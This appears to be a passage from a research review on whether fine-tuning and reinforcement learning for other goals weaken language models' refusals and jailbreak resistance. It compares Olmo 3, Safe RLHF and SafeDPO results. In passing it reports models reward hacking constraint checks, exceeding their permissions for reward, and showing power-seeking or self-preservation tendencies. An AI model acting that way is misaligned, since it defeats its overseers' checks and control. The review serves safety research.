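The model trained with verifiable rewards gained less than a point on MATH500 and about one problem out of 30 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Training that changes a model so little will have little effect on its refusals. A better test would train copies of the same model on the same problems, one with each method, and compare harmful answers at checkpoints with equal maths accuracy.

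Results from Qwen2.5-7B provide some evidence that large performance gains can come with little loss of safety. Training with verifiable rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2%, while harmful answers increased by only 2.6 points. However, it was a base model, so this doesn't show that the same training would preserve refusals learned in safety training.

Reasoning style may also have contributed to the supervised models' high rates. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on and off. With the same weights, its safety score on requests involving deception was 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without. In a separately trained reasoning model, they found more unsafe material in the whole response than in the final answer. OpenThinker and s1.1 are also reasoning models, so part of the 24.8 points could come from the extended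 reasoning they learned rather than from supervised training itself.

Jia and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on one safety dataset, STAR-1. In their initial comparison, supervised fine-tuning made a reasoning model safer while roughly preserving its maths ability, and reinforcement learning improved both safety and maths ability. Because both methods used the same dataset, they are more closely matched here than in Cho and colleagues' comparison. However, the training target was safety itself, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning on another behaviour would preserve refusal.

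Cho and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reward being verifiable. Their experiment doesn't isolate that factor, because every model trained with reinforcement learning had a verifiable reward. The benefit could also come from the model learning on its own answers instead of copying someone else's. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts with a preference-based reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

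### Reinforcement learning under attack

Cho and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests without a jailbreak, although they call the tests adversarial. The only unusual element was that the researchers began every answer with "Let's think step by step". If refusal depends on the first few tokens of an answer, this opening could weaken it a little. The models that the researchers trained themselves had also used the opening in maths training, where a solution always followed it.

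Tests that use only plain harmful requests may miss safety damage from reinforcement learning, just as they missed the damage to Llama-3 from training on coding data. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The two groups had similar safety scores on plain harmful requests, but attacks that exploited the search tool worked better on the models trained by reinforcement learning.

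A model that searched before it had a chance to refuse gave more harmful answers than one that searched afterwards. Instruction-tuned models tended to turn a harmful request into a safer query, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering. The models trained by reinforcement learning more often repeated the request itself and kept searching until they found an answer. One would expect this if training had rewarded finding answers and never rewarded declining to search.

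A verifiable reward, which a program checks, can also directly encourage rule-breaking. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which a policy could earn more reward by exceeding its permissions. Before training, the policy completed 72.9% of attempts safely when its permissions were restricted. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while subtracting reward for violations raised it to 91.7%. These tasks test whether the policy follows rules and don't involve jailbreaks.

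Reinforcement learning can also make a model answer as readily as supervised reasoning training does. Tu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and it left 63 factual questions unanswered, fewer than the supervised model described earlier. If it answered harmful requests as readily, reinforcement learning would offer little protection, but we can't tell that from factual questions.

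### Reinforcement learning for instruction-following

Verifiable rewards can also teach a model to follow exact instructions, such as including a required keyword. Of the kinds of policy training, this is the closest to this report's question. Researchers have shown that it works well, but no one has tested whether it makes models easier to jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues trained models on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged style and content. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. After this training, a version of Tülu 3 that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning satisfied 84.5% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of exact instructions, up from 68.4%. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.4%, and its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

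Peng and colleagues conclude that the training leaves general abilities intact, but they tested instruction-following, chat, maths and language understanding, not refusal. Their trained models and Tülu 3 are both public, so anyone could run jailbreak prompts on the versions from before and after training. Jailbreaks that add constraints to a harmful request would be especially informative because they would test the theory of competing objectives.

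In principle, the result should depend on how the reward treats refusals. Many verifiers check only the constraints in a request, so a refusal that meets a word limit gets the same reward as a harmful answer that meets it. Other constraints, such as a required keyword or a rule against apologising, would be harder to satisfy while refusing.

But a reward that ignores the request also causes a problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in five model configurations. After training on a constraint-only reward, the models met the constraints in 44.9% of prompts, up from 27.0%, but the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. The models had learned to satisfy the constraint while neglecting the question, a form of reward hacking. The smallest model's answers shrank from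 an average of 485 tokens to 152.

Yoon and colleagues didn't report jailbreak results, but their findings show how a jailbreak test could mislead. In an invented example, a model refuses 80% of jailbreak prompts before training, and its answers to the rest score 0.75 for usefulness to an attacker. After training, it refuses only 50%, but its answers to the rest contain so little detail that they score 0.25. The average StrongREJECT score falls from 0.15 to 0.125, so a study that reported only the average would make the model look safer, even though the share of prompts it answers has risen from 20% to 50%.

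Some remedies for reward hacking could make refusals less rewarding. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a check that the answer fulfils the intent of the instruction, and rewarded only answers that passed both this check and the constraint checks. The rate of reward hacking fell from 14.5% to 7.6% on prompts designed to reveal it. The main evaluations measured instruction-following and general ability.

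If a harmful request appeared in the training data, a strict check of intent would give every refusal a score of zero, while an answer that complied and met the constraints would earn the full reward. This is the worst case in the earlier theory, in which training pushes compliance towards 100%. A developer could avoid it by removing harmful requests from the training prompts or by counting a suitable refusal as a pass. Removing the requests would still leave any effects that spread from harmless prompts through shared weights.

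CALIF, the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, may weaken refusals less. It gives a small bonus to answers that meet at least some of the constraints and are about as likely as the starting model's own answers when the constraints are absent. If the starting model would refuse a harmful request, a refusal could get the bonus, while a harmful answer would usually be too unlikely to get it. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6% and kept answer quality at 4.6. A test on harmful requests would show whether it also protects refusals.

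A stronger KL penalty is a simpler option, but Yoon and colleagues found that it removed most of the benefit of training. These are the results for their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | KL weight | Constraints met | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Constraint reward | 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Constraint reward | 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

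At a weight of 0.001, which Vennemeyer and colleagues and Cho and colleagues also used, the penalty didn't stop answer quality from collapsing. At 0.05 it preserved quality, but training raised the share of constraints the model met by less than one percentage point. If refusals respond to the penalty as answer quality does, a weight large enough to preserve them could also prevent the model from learning to follow instructions.

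## Stage-by-stage safety scores of released models

Some developers publish a model's test scores after each stage of its training. When these include both instruction-following and jailbreak tests, readers can see whether one score rose as the other fell. The most detailed record, for the Olmo 3 models, shows different results for chat and reasoning models. The chat models refused most jailbreaks at first, but later training made them less resistant as it improved their instruction-following. The reasoning models refused few jailbreaks at first, and reinforcement learning improved both their resistance and their instruction-following.

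### Early results by stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early study of this kind, Li and colleagues found the rise in privacy leakage mentioned earlier, little net change in toxicity, and much more stereotyping. The share of biased statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

The models initially failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral actions as wrong, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. But the ethics test included only immoral actions, so "yes, that's wrong" was always the right answer, while "yes" was always the wrong answer on the stereotyping test. A greater tendency to say yes could therefore explain both the better ethics scores and the worse stereotyping scores. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether judgement had improved.

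The study did not test jailbreaks. Some runs used a system prompt with instructions to be toxic or biased, but that doesn't test whether the models refuse harmful requests. The models also started as base models, so they had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to weaken.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports instruction-following and safety scores for a 405-billion-parameter model. During DPO, the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows exact instructions, rose by 2.6 points, while its safety score fell by 2.2. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores by about a point. The safety score averages six tests, so we can't tell from it whether lower resistance to jailbreaks caused the drop.

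### Olmo 3 at each stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports separate jailbreak scores. Its Instruct models answer directly, while its Think models write out their reasoning first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Higher is better in every column of the table below. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions that the developers did not use during development. The DAN, JailbreakTrigger and harmful WildJailbreak columns give the percentage of jailbreak prompts that the model refused. StrongREJECT is a graded safety score, mostly on jailbreak prompts. The last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts, written to look like jailbreaks, that the model answered.

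| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | Safety average | DAN | Jailbreak-Trigger | WildJailbreak, harmful | Strong-REJECT | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, supervised | 82.4 | – | 87.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tülu 3 405B, DPO | 85.0 | – | 85.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tülu 3 405B, reinforcement learning | 86.0 | – | 86.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, supervised | 81.7 | 27.4 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 93.5 | 88.1 |
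| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 89.9 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 89.2 | 96.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 32.3 | 87.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, supervised | 87.7 | 29.7 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 86.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, DPO | 87.3 | 36.3 | 88.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 51.5 | 89.3 | 99.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
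| Olmo 3 7B Think, supervised | 77.9 | 30.0 | 65.8 | 19.3 | 64.8 | 23.4 | 74.8 | 99.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 65.2 | 27.5 | 75.5 | 98.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 70.7 | 23.4 | 72.0 | 39.0 | 79.0 | 98.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, supervised | 83.9 | 37.0 | 64.8 | 16.7 | 68.3 | 17.6 | 75.9 | 99.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 65.3 | 15.6 | 69.6 | 17.5 | 77.2 | 99.6 |
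| Olmo 3 32B Think, reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 68.8 | 20.2 | 73.3 | 25.6 | 80.8 | 99.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 83.6 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 71.7 | 90.5 | 92.3 |

(A summary table in the same paper gives slightly different IFEval scores for a few of these models, by at most 1.7 points.)

Reinforcement learning on the 7B Instruct model is the only step that clearly fits the concern that training for one alignment goal makes models easier to jailbreak. Both instruction-following scores rose and all four measures of jailbreak resistance fell. DPO on the 32B Instruct model comes close, since IFBench rose by 6.6 points and resistance fell sharply, but IFEval hardly changed. DPO on the 7B Instruct model weakened resistance on three of the four tests, with little change in instruction-following.

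The other training steps don't fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning improved both instruction-following and jailbreak resistance in the Think models. In the 32B Instruct model, it improved instruction-following slightly, while jailbreak resistance stayed the same or recovered. DPO made the Think models slightly worse at following instructions and left their jailbreak resistance about the same or a little better.

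### Chat models that lost resistance

The Instruct models are the better test of whether later training makes models refuse less, because they refused 81% to 94% of the jailbreak prompts after supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the 7B and 32B models both scored higher on both instruction-following tests and lower on all four measures of jailbreak resistance. The 7B model's refusal rate on DAN prompts fell from 90.0% to 75.2%, and the 32B model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 83.5% to 60.5%.

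Chance is unlikely to explain the drops in the 7B model's scores on DAN, JailbreakTrigger and WildJailbreak after the reinforcement learning step. Each drop has a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, even if the scores before and after are treated as independent samples from a single run. Prompts built on the same template aren't fully independent, which weakens each result, but three drops together are harder to attribute to chance than one.

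The safety average hides much of this. During DPO, the 7B model's average rose from 89.5 to 89.9, although its refusal rate fell by 7.1 points on DAN prompts and 8.4 points on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. These drops were offset by a 6.6-point gain on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests without jailbreak templates, and by the model answering more harmless prompts. Tülu 3's average could hide similar changes.

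Part of the loss in safety accompanied a drop in needless refusals. During DPO, the 7B model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell by 8.4 points and its score on harmless ones rose by 8.3, as one would expect from a general shift towards answering. The 32B model lost 32.0 points and gained 12.7, a much worse result, although it could have gained at most 13.1 points on the harmless prompts. A developer might accept the 7B model's result, but both models became easier to jailbreak.

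The chosen answers in the DPO data may explain the drop. A lack of safety data doesn't, since safety prompts made up about 5% of the supervised data for the Instruct models and about 10% of the DPO data. Ettinger and colleagues built many of the DPO pairs by preferring an answer from Qwen3 32B to one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In their tests, Qwen3 32B in its non-thinking mode refused only 25.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts. If they paired answers to jailbreak prompts this way, many of the preferred answers were probably harmful. The preference data are public, so anyone could check by counting the refusals among the chosen answers.

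### Reasoning models that gained resistance

The Think models had little jailbreak resistance to lose. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32B model refused 16.7% of DAN prompts and 17.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, so its later gains can't show that training preserves strong refusals. They do show that instruction-following can improve greatly without making a model easier to jailbreak.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative comparison because the two models differ only in how long they were trained. After the first release, the developers continued the same reinforcement learning run on the same data, from 750 steps to 2,300. The IFBench score rose by 20.5 points, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts by 46.1, and refusals of DAN prompts by 34.5. This is the opposite of what Vennemeyer and colleagues found when they trained models for longer on other tasks, mostly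 with supervised methods.

Some of the gain came from the model refusing more prompts of every kind. It answered 92.3% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 99.7%. But refusals rose about six times as much on the harmful prompts, so a uniform increase in refusal doesn't explain the whole gain.

The reason for the gain is unclear. The training data covered maths, coding, instruction-following and general chat, but not safety as a separate domain. For chat prompts, a language model scored each answer partly by comparing it with a reference answer. If some of those prompts were harmful and their reference answers were refusals, this scoring would have rewarded refusing. In their summary of the longer run, the developers highlight maths, reasoning and instruction-following and describe most other scores as largely unchanged, even though the safety average rose by nearly 15 points.

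Across the nine steps in the Olmo 3 rows, larger gains on IFBench tended to accompany larger gains in refusal on harmful WildJailbreak prompts (rank correlation +0.58). Nine steps are too few for this correlation to be statistically significant, and the models are closely related, but the result does not support a general trade-off between the two.

### What changes between stages

Each training stage usually changes the data, the training method and the amount of training at once. For the Instruct models, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million prompts, while DPO used at most 260,000, along with a different loss and answers from different models. If resistance to jailbreaks falls during DPO, any of these differences could be the cause.

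The move from Think to Instruct shows how much the data can matter when the method stays the same. The developers started supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct models from the supervised Think models. In the 7B model, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 23.4% to 80.9%, while IFEval rose by 3.8 points and IFBench fell by 2.6. The safety prompts in both stages came from the same three datasets and made up a similar share of the data (about 4% and 5%). The Think data paired those prompts with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek R1, whereas the Instruct data had no reasoning traces. Who wrote the answers, and whether they included reasoning, probably mattered more than the number of safety examples.

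The safety scores also aren't fully independent of the choices Ettinger and colleagues made, because they ran the six tests in the safety average during development. They tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, compared benchmark results and read sample answers before choosing a checkpoint. For the Instruct models, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates and kept the best result. StrongREJECT was outside the development set, and its scores moved in the same direction as those on most of the other jailbreak tests.

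Their development experiments include cleaner comparisons, but the published results don't include safety scores. In one experiment, adding instruction-following data to a fixed supervised mix raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1. In another, they took a 7B Think model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on instruction-following data alone. As IFEval rose, scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell. That run is very close to the fine-tuned policy design, and if the developers kept the checkpoints, only the jailbreak tests still need to be run.

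### Independent tests of Olmo 3

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two collections of harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. These are the shares of final answers that it judged unsafe:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
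| Instruct, supervised | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and the Think models. This conflicts with the developers' HarmBench results, which improved during DPO for both models. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the effect of DPO on plain harmful requests is uncertain. The final Instruct model isn't the safest checkpoint in its line on either the tests in this table or the developers' jailbreak tests.

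Latif and colleagues also tested the RL-Zero models, which the Olmo team trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. One of them learned from instruction-following data alone:

| Training data | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% |
| Instruction-following | 10.3% |
| Mixture of all four domains | 20.2% |
| Coding | 25.7% |
| Maths | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

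Instruction-following data produced the lowest rate, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning for one alignment goal made models easier to jailbreak. But the base model hadn't been through safety training, so it had few learned refusals to lose. A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean the model refused, because the judge counted only substantive help as unsafe. A model that met the constraints but neglected the question, as Yoon and colleagues' models did, would be scored as safe.

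The increase after general chat training is easier to explain, because the Olmo team's instructions for judging chat answers mention helpfulness, accuracy and detail but not harm. Complying with a harmful request could therefore earn more reward than refusing, unless the reference answer was a refusal.

Scores from the end of a stage can also hide large changes within it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things like power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. On 76 test items, the rate rose from 25% after supervised fine-tuning to 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to about 12% by the end. Jailbreak resistance could similarly worsen and then recover, though this test didn't measure it. The 7B Instruct model had only 450 steps of reinforcement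 learning, so its losses in jailbreak resistance might have reversed with more training. Running jailbreak prompts on intermediate checkpoints and on a longer run would show whether this happens.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers' reports also compare new models with older ones. The Olmo tables contain a case in which a model follows instructions better than its predecessor and is easier to jailbreak, but only at one size:

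| Test | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 26.7 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
| DAN | 92.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 85.8 | 79.2 | 77.0 | 85.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 76.8 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 60.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 89.4 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 91.7 |

The 7B model got worse on all four jailbreak tests, and the 32B model got better on all four. Better instruction-following can't fully explain either change. The new models also have different base models and training data, so these comparisons are even less controlled than those between stages.

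Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better-known example, but it provides weaker evidence about jailbreaks. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reports that it did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's automated safety tests when responding to text and 9.6% worse when responding to images. TechCrunch's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* reports that the new model followed instructions better and that Google attributed part of the decline to false positives. The tests measured how often answers broke Google's content policies, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean the model is easier to jailbreak.

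Later Gemini models don't show the same decline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 3.9% fewer text policy violations than Gemini 3 Flash and no change on images. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* also reports better safety than the previous version, and slightly more unjustified refusals. The Flash-Lite scores come from automated tests rather than red teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards, so they too are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

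## Experiments on keeping refusal intact while training another behaviour

Developers can try to protect refusal by adding a separate reward for safety, mixing safety examples into the training data, or limiting how training changes the model. If one of these methods stops harmful answers from increasing, its absence was probably part of the cause. This evidence is weaker if the method would make any model safer, including one that had never learned to refuse. Most of these experiments start from models with little safety training, so they test whether a model can learn refusal alongside another behaviour, not whether a model that already refuses would keep doing so.

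### Separate models for reward and harm

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, so the two scores had to be weighted against each other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 2 in objecting to setting this balance by hand, and proposes adjusting it automatically during training.

Crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Harmful answers should score above zero and safe ones below it.

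The policy then trains for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant that sets the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises harm. It rises while $J_C$ is above zero and falls once the policy is within the limit, which shifts the emphasis of training back to helpfulness.

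In the bookshop example, suppose the spoiler has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The combined score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost:

| $\lambda$ | Spoiler | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Now the shop trains its reward model further on four-line answers, and the spoiler's reward rises to 5. The cost model has its own weights, so its scores don't change. But at $\lambda = 1$ the spoiler now scores 3, while the refusal still scores 2. So separating the two models doesn't protect the final ranking unless $\lambda$ rises too. In Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ would rise during the next round of policy training if spoilers pushed the average cost over the limit. A fixed $\lambda$ would leave the spoiler ranked above the refusal.

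Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training. The share of its answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, its Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The test included red-teaming prompts, but the harmful-answer rate combines them with other prompts. The tested attacks also resembled the ones used in training, because the researchers added successful attacks to the training prompts and held out 10% of each batch for the test.

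Safe RLHF also tested whether separate labels mattered by training a policy on crowdworkers' single overall preferences for the first-round answers. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with the Safe RLHF method. The crowdworkers also agreed less often on the overall preference (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%). This is good evidence that combining both aims in one label is part of the problem. Policies trained with $\lambda$ fixed at one of seven values, from 0.01 to 100, did worse than the adaptive version, either sacrificing one aim or improving both by less.

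None of this tests preservation, because about half of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful to begin with.

### Reordering the preference pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, get a similar effect without a reward model or a cost model. They start with pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and edit them before running DPO. They keep a pair unchanged if the preferred answer is safe, swap the two answers if only the rejected one is safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. An optional margin then pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. In theory, the best policy under this objective never gives an unsafe answer, provided the starting policy has some chance of giving a safe answer to each prompt.

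They compared it with other methods on XSTest, using GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe preferred answer removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness pairs | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The first two rows are the most useful for identifying the cause. Removing every pair that rewarded an unsafe answer raised the safety rate by only 12 points, so the harmful "chosen" answers were a small part of the problem. The training data also needed pairs that ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one. Developers who only filter harmful answers out of preference data may therefore improve safety very little.

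SafeDPO got its perfect score while refusing about one in eight harmless requests. In a human evaluation, it scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF (0.932 and 0.497). The supervised model that both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues reported a large gain in helpfulness where this evaluation found a drop, and Kim and colleagues attribute such disagreements to different definitions of helpfulness. A refusal can be the right answer to a harmful question and still count as unhelpful.

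SafeDPO's results may also depend heavily on the setup. Kim and colleagues report about 97% harmless answers on the PKU-SafeRLHF benchmark. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) reports 45% and 47% for SafeDPO at two margin settings, using the same automatic scorer, with very large variation (±20 and ±30 points). It isn't a direct replication, because it used a different starting model and different safety data. Neither paper's main experiments include a set of jailbreak prompts.

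### A fixed penalty, tested with jailbreaks

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the weak point of Safe RLHF is its cost model. Ranking two safe answers forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. Five answers to a prompt produce ten pairwise rankings but only five safety labels, so the rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. They also found that the cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

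Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe. They also fix $\lambda$ and apply it only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta), 0\}.$$

If $\lambda$ is at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$, the best policy provably exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 100. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate value by experiment. The guarantee also covers only the average cost estimated by the cost model, so it doesn't ensure that any particular jailbreak will fail.

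On 120 jailbreak prompts that the model hadn't seen, the new method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the new method's own cost model judged the answers, and it had also supplied the safety signal during training. When people compared the two methods' answers to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, the new method won on harmlessness 677 times and lost 455 times, with 40 ties. It also won on helpfulness, 602 to 503. The human comparisons therefore favour the new method, but by less than the automatic scores do. The jailbreak label is also doubtful, since the paper's example simply asks how to launder money through a business.

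There was no obvious cost in over-refusal. People counted 225 correct non-refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF.

The old cost model may be more accurate than Pandit and colleagues' results suggest. It reportedly marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, although people confirmed that at least 714 were. Dai and colleagues, however, found that their cost models classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly. The two tests used different prompts, but a mismatch in how Pandit and colleagues applied the scores could also explain a gap this large.

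### What happens when the reward has no safety term

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one policy purely for helpfulness, using supervised examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts that contained no requests for unsafe content. They compared it with a policy that also learned from human safety data and with one that received an extra reward based on rules.

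For the rule-based reward, a language model estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental" are true of an answer. With $\phi_i$ for these probabilities and related features, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that the total ranks a good refusal above a judgmental one, and both above a harmful answer. For requests that deserve an answer, refusals rank lower. These are the results for the largest policies:

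| Training | No unsafe content, human review | Harmless requests not refused, human review | No unsafe content, WildChat | Harmless requests not refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 69.34% | 99.5% |
| With human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 99.82% | 95.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 96.03% | 99.5% |

The WildChat column uses the paper's own rules to judge answers to 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection. By that measure, 31% of the helpful-only policy's answers were unsafe, though a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 14% as unsafe. Adding safety data made a large difference, even though it was only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

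The helpful-only reward model did not separate good refusals from harmful answers. Unlike the reward models trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, it didn't score the harmful answers higher, probably because OpenAI's helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests. Reinforcement learning made the helpful-only policy somewhat safer than its supervised version. Mu and colleagues suspect this is because the data encouraged politeness. However, this policy had little trained refusal behaviour to lose.

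In a variant that comes closer to testing whether refusals survive later training, the researchers included examples of good refusals in supervised training, then used only the helpfulness reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy was safer than the helpful-only policy but less safe than the one that kept the rule-based reward throughout. This suggests that safety examples in supervised training don't fully replace a safety term in the reinforcement learning reward. Comparing the policy's refusals just before and after reinforcement learning would show whether it lost any.

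The policy trained on human safety data refused 15.3% of harmless requests in the human review, compared with 3.0% for the policy trained with rule-based rewards. An earlier version refused every harmless prompt in the internal test because too few of its training pairs ranked a needless refusal low. All three policies scored similarly on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The rule-based method is practical for anyone who trains a reward model further, because refitting its weights takes only minutes on a laptop. The weights suit one particular reward model, so further training could make them too small, as it did with $\lambda$ in the bookshop. The main tests have no dedicated jailbreak set, so they don't measure whether the rules still work when a request is disguised.

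### Mixing in safety examples

Many developers fine-tune a finished model directly and have no reward to adjust. They can change the training method by using KL-regularised tuning, ORPO or inoculation prompting, but adding safety examples to the data is simpler.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this on two versions of Llama-2-7B that they had taught to follow instructions. One had also learned from 7,774 safety examples, and the other had no safety training. Before further fine-tuning, the two gave harmful answers to 3.33% and 63.33% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained both on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries. In one condition, they added safety examples equal to 3% of the data. In another, they added 1% with a secret trigger phrase, which the provider later inserts into prompts to call up safe behaviour. These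 are the rates of harmful answers afterwards:

| Earlier safety training | New task | Nothing added | 3% safety examples | 1% with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alpaca | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |
| Yes | Summaries | 29.67% | 2.67% | 2.00% |
| No | Alpaca | 55.33% | 31.67% | 26.00% |
| No | Summaries | 55.67% | 17.67% | 26.33% |

For the safety-trained model, ordinary safety examples prevented all of the damage from training on summaries but only about a third of the damage from training on Alpaca. The same examples also made the model without safety training much safer. That model had no trained refusals to preserve, so at least part of the benefit comes from new safety training. With the trigger, however, the safety-trained model ended up far safer than the one without safety training on both tasks, which suggests that the trigger helps to bring out refusals learned earlier.

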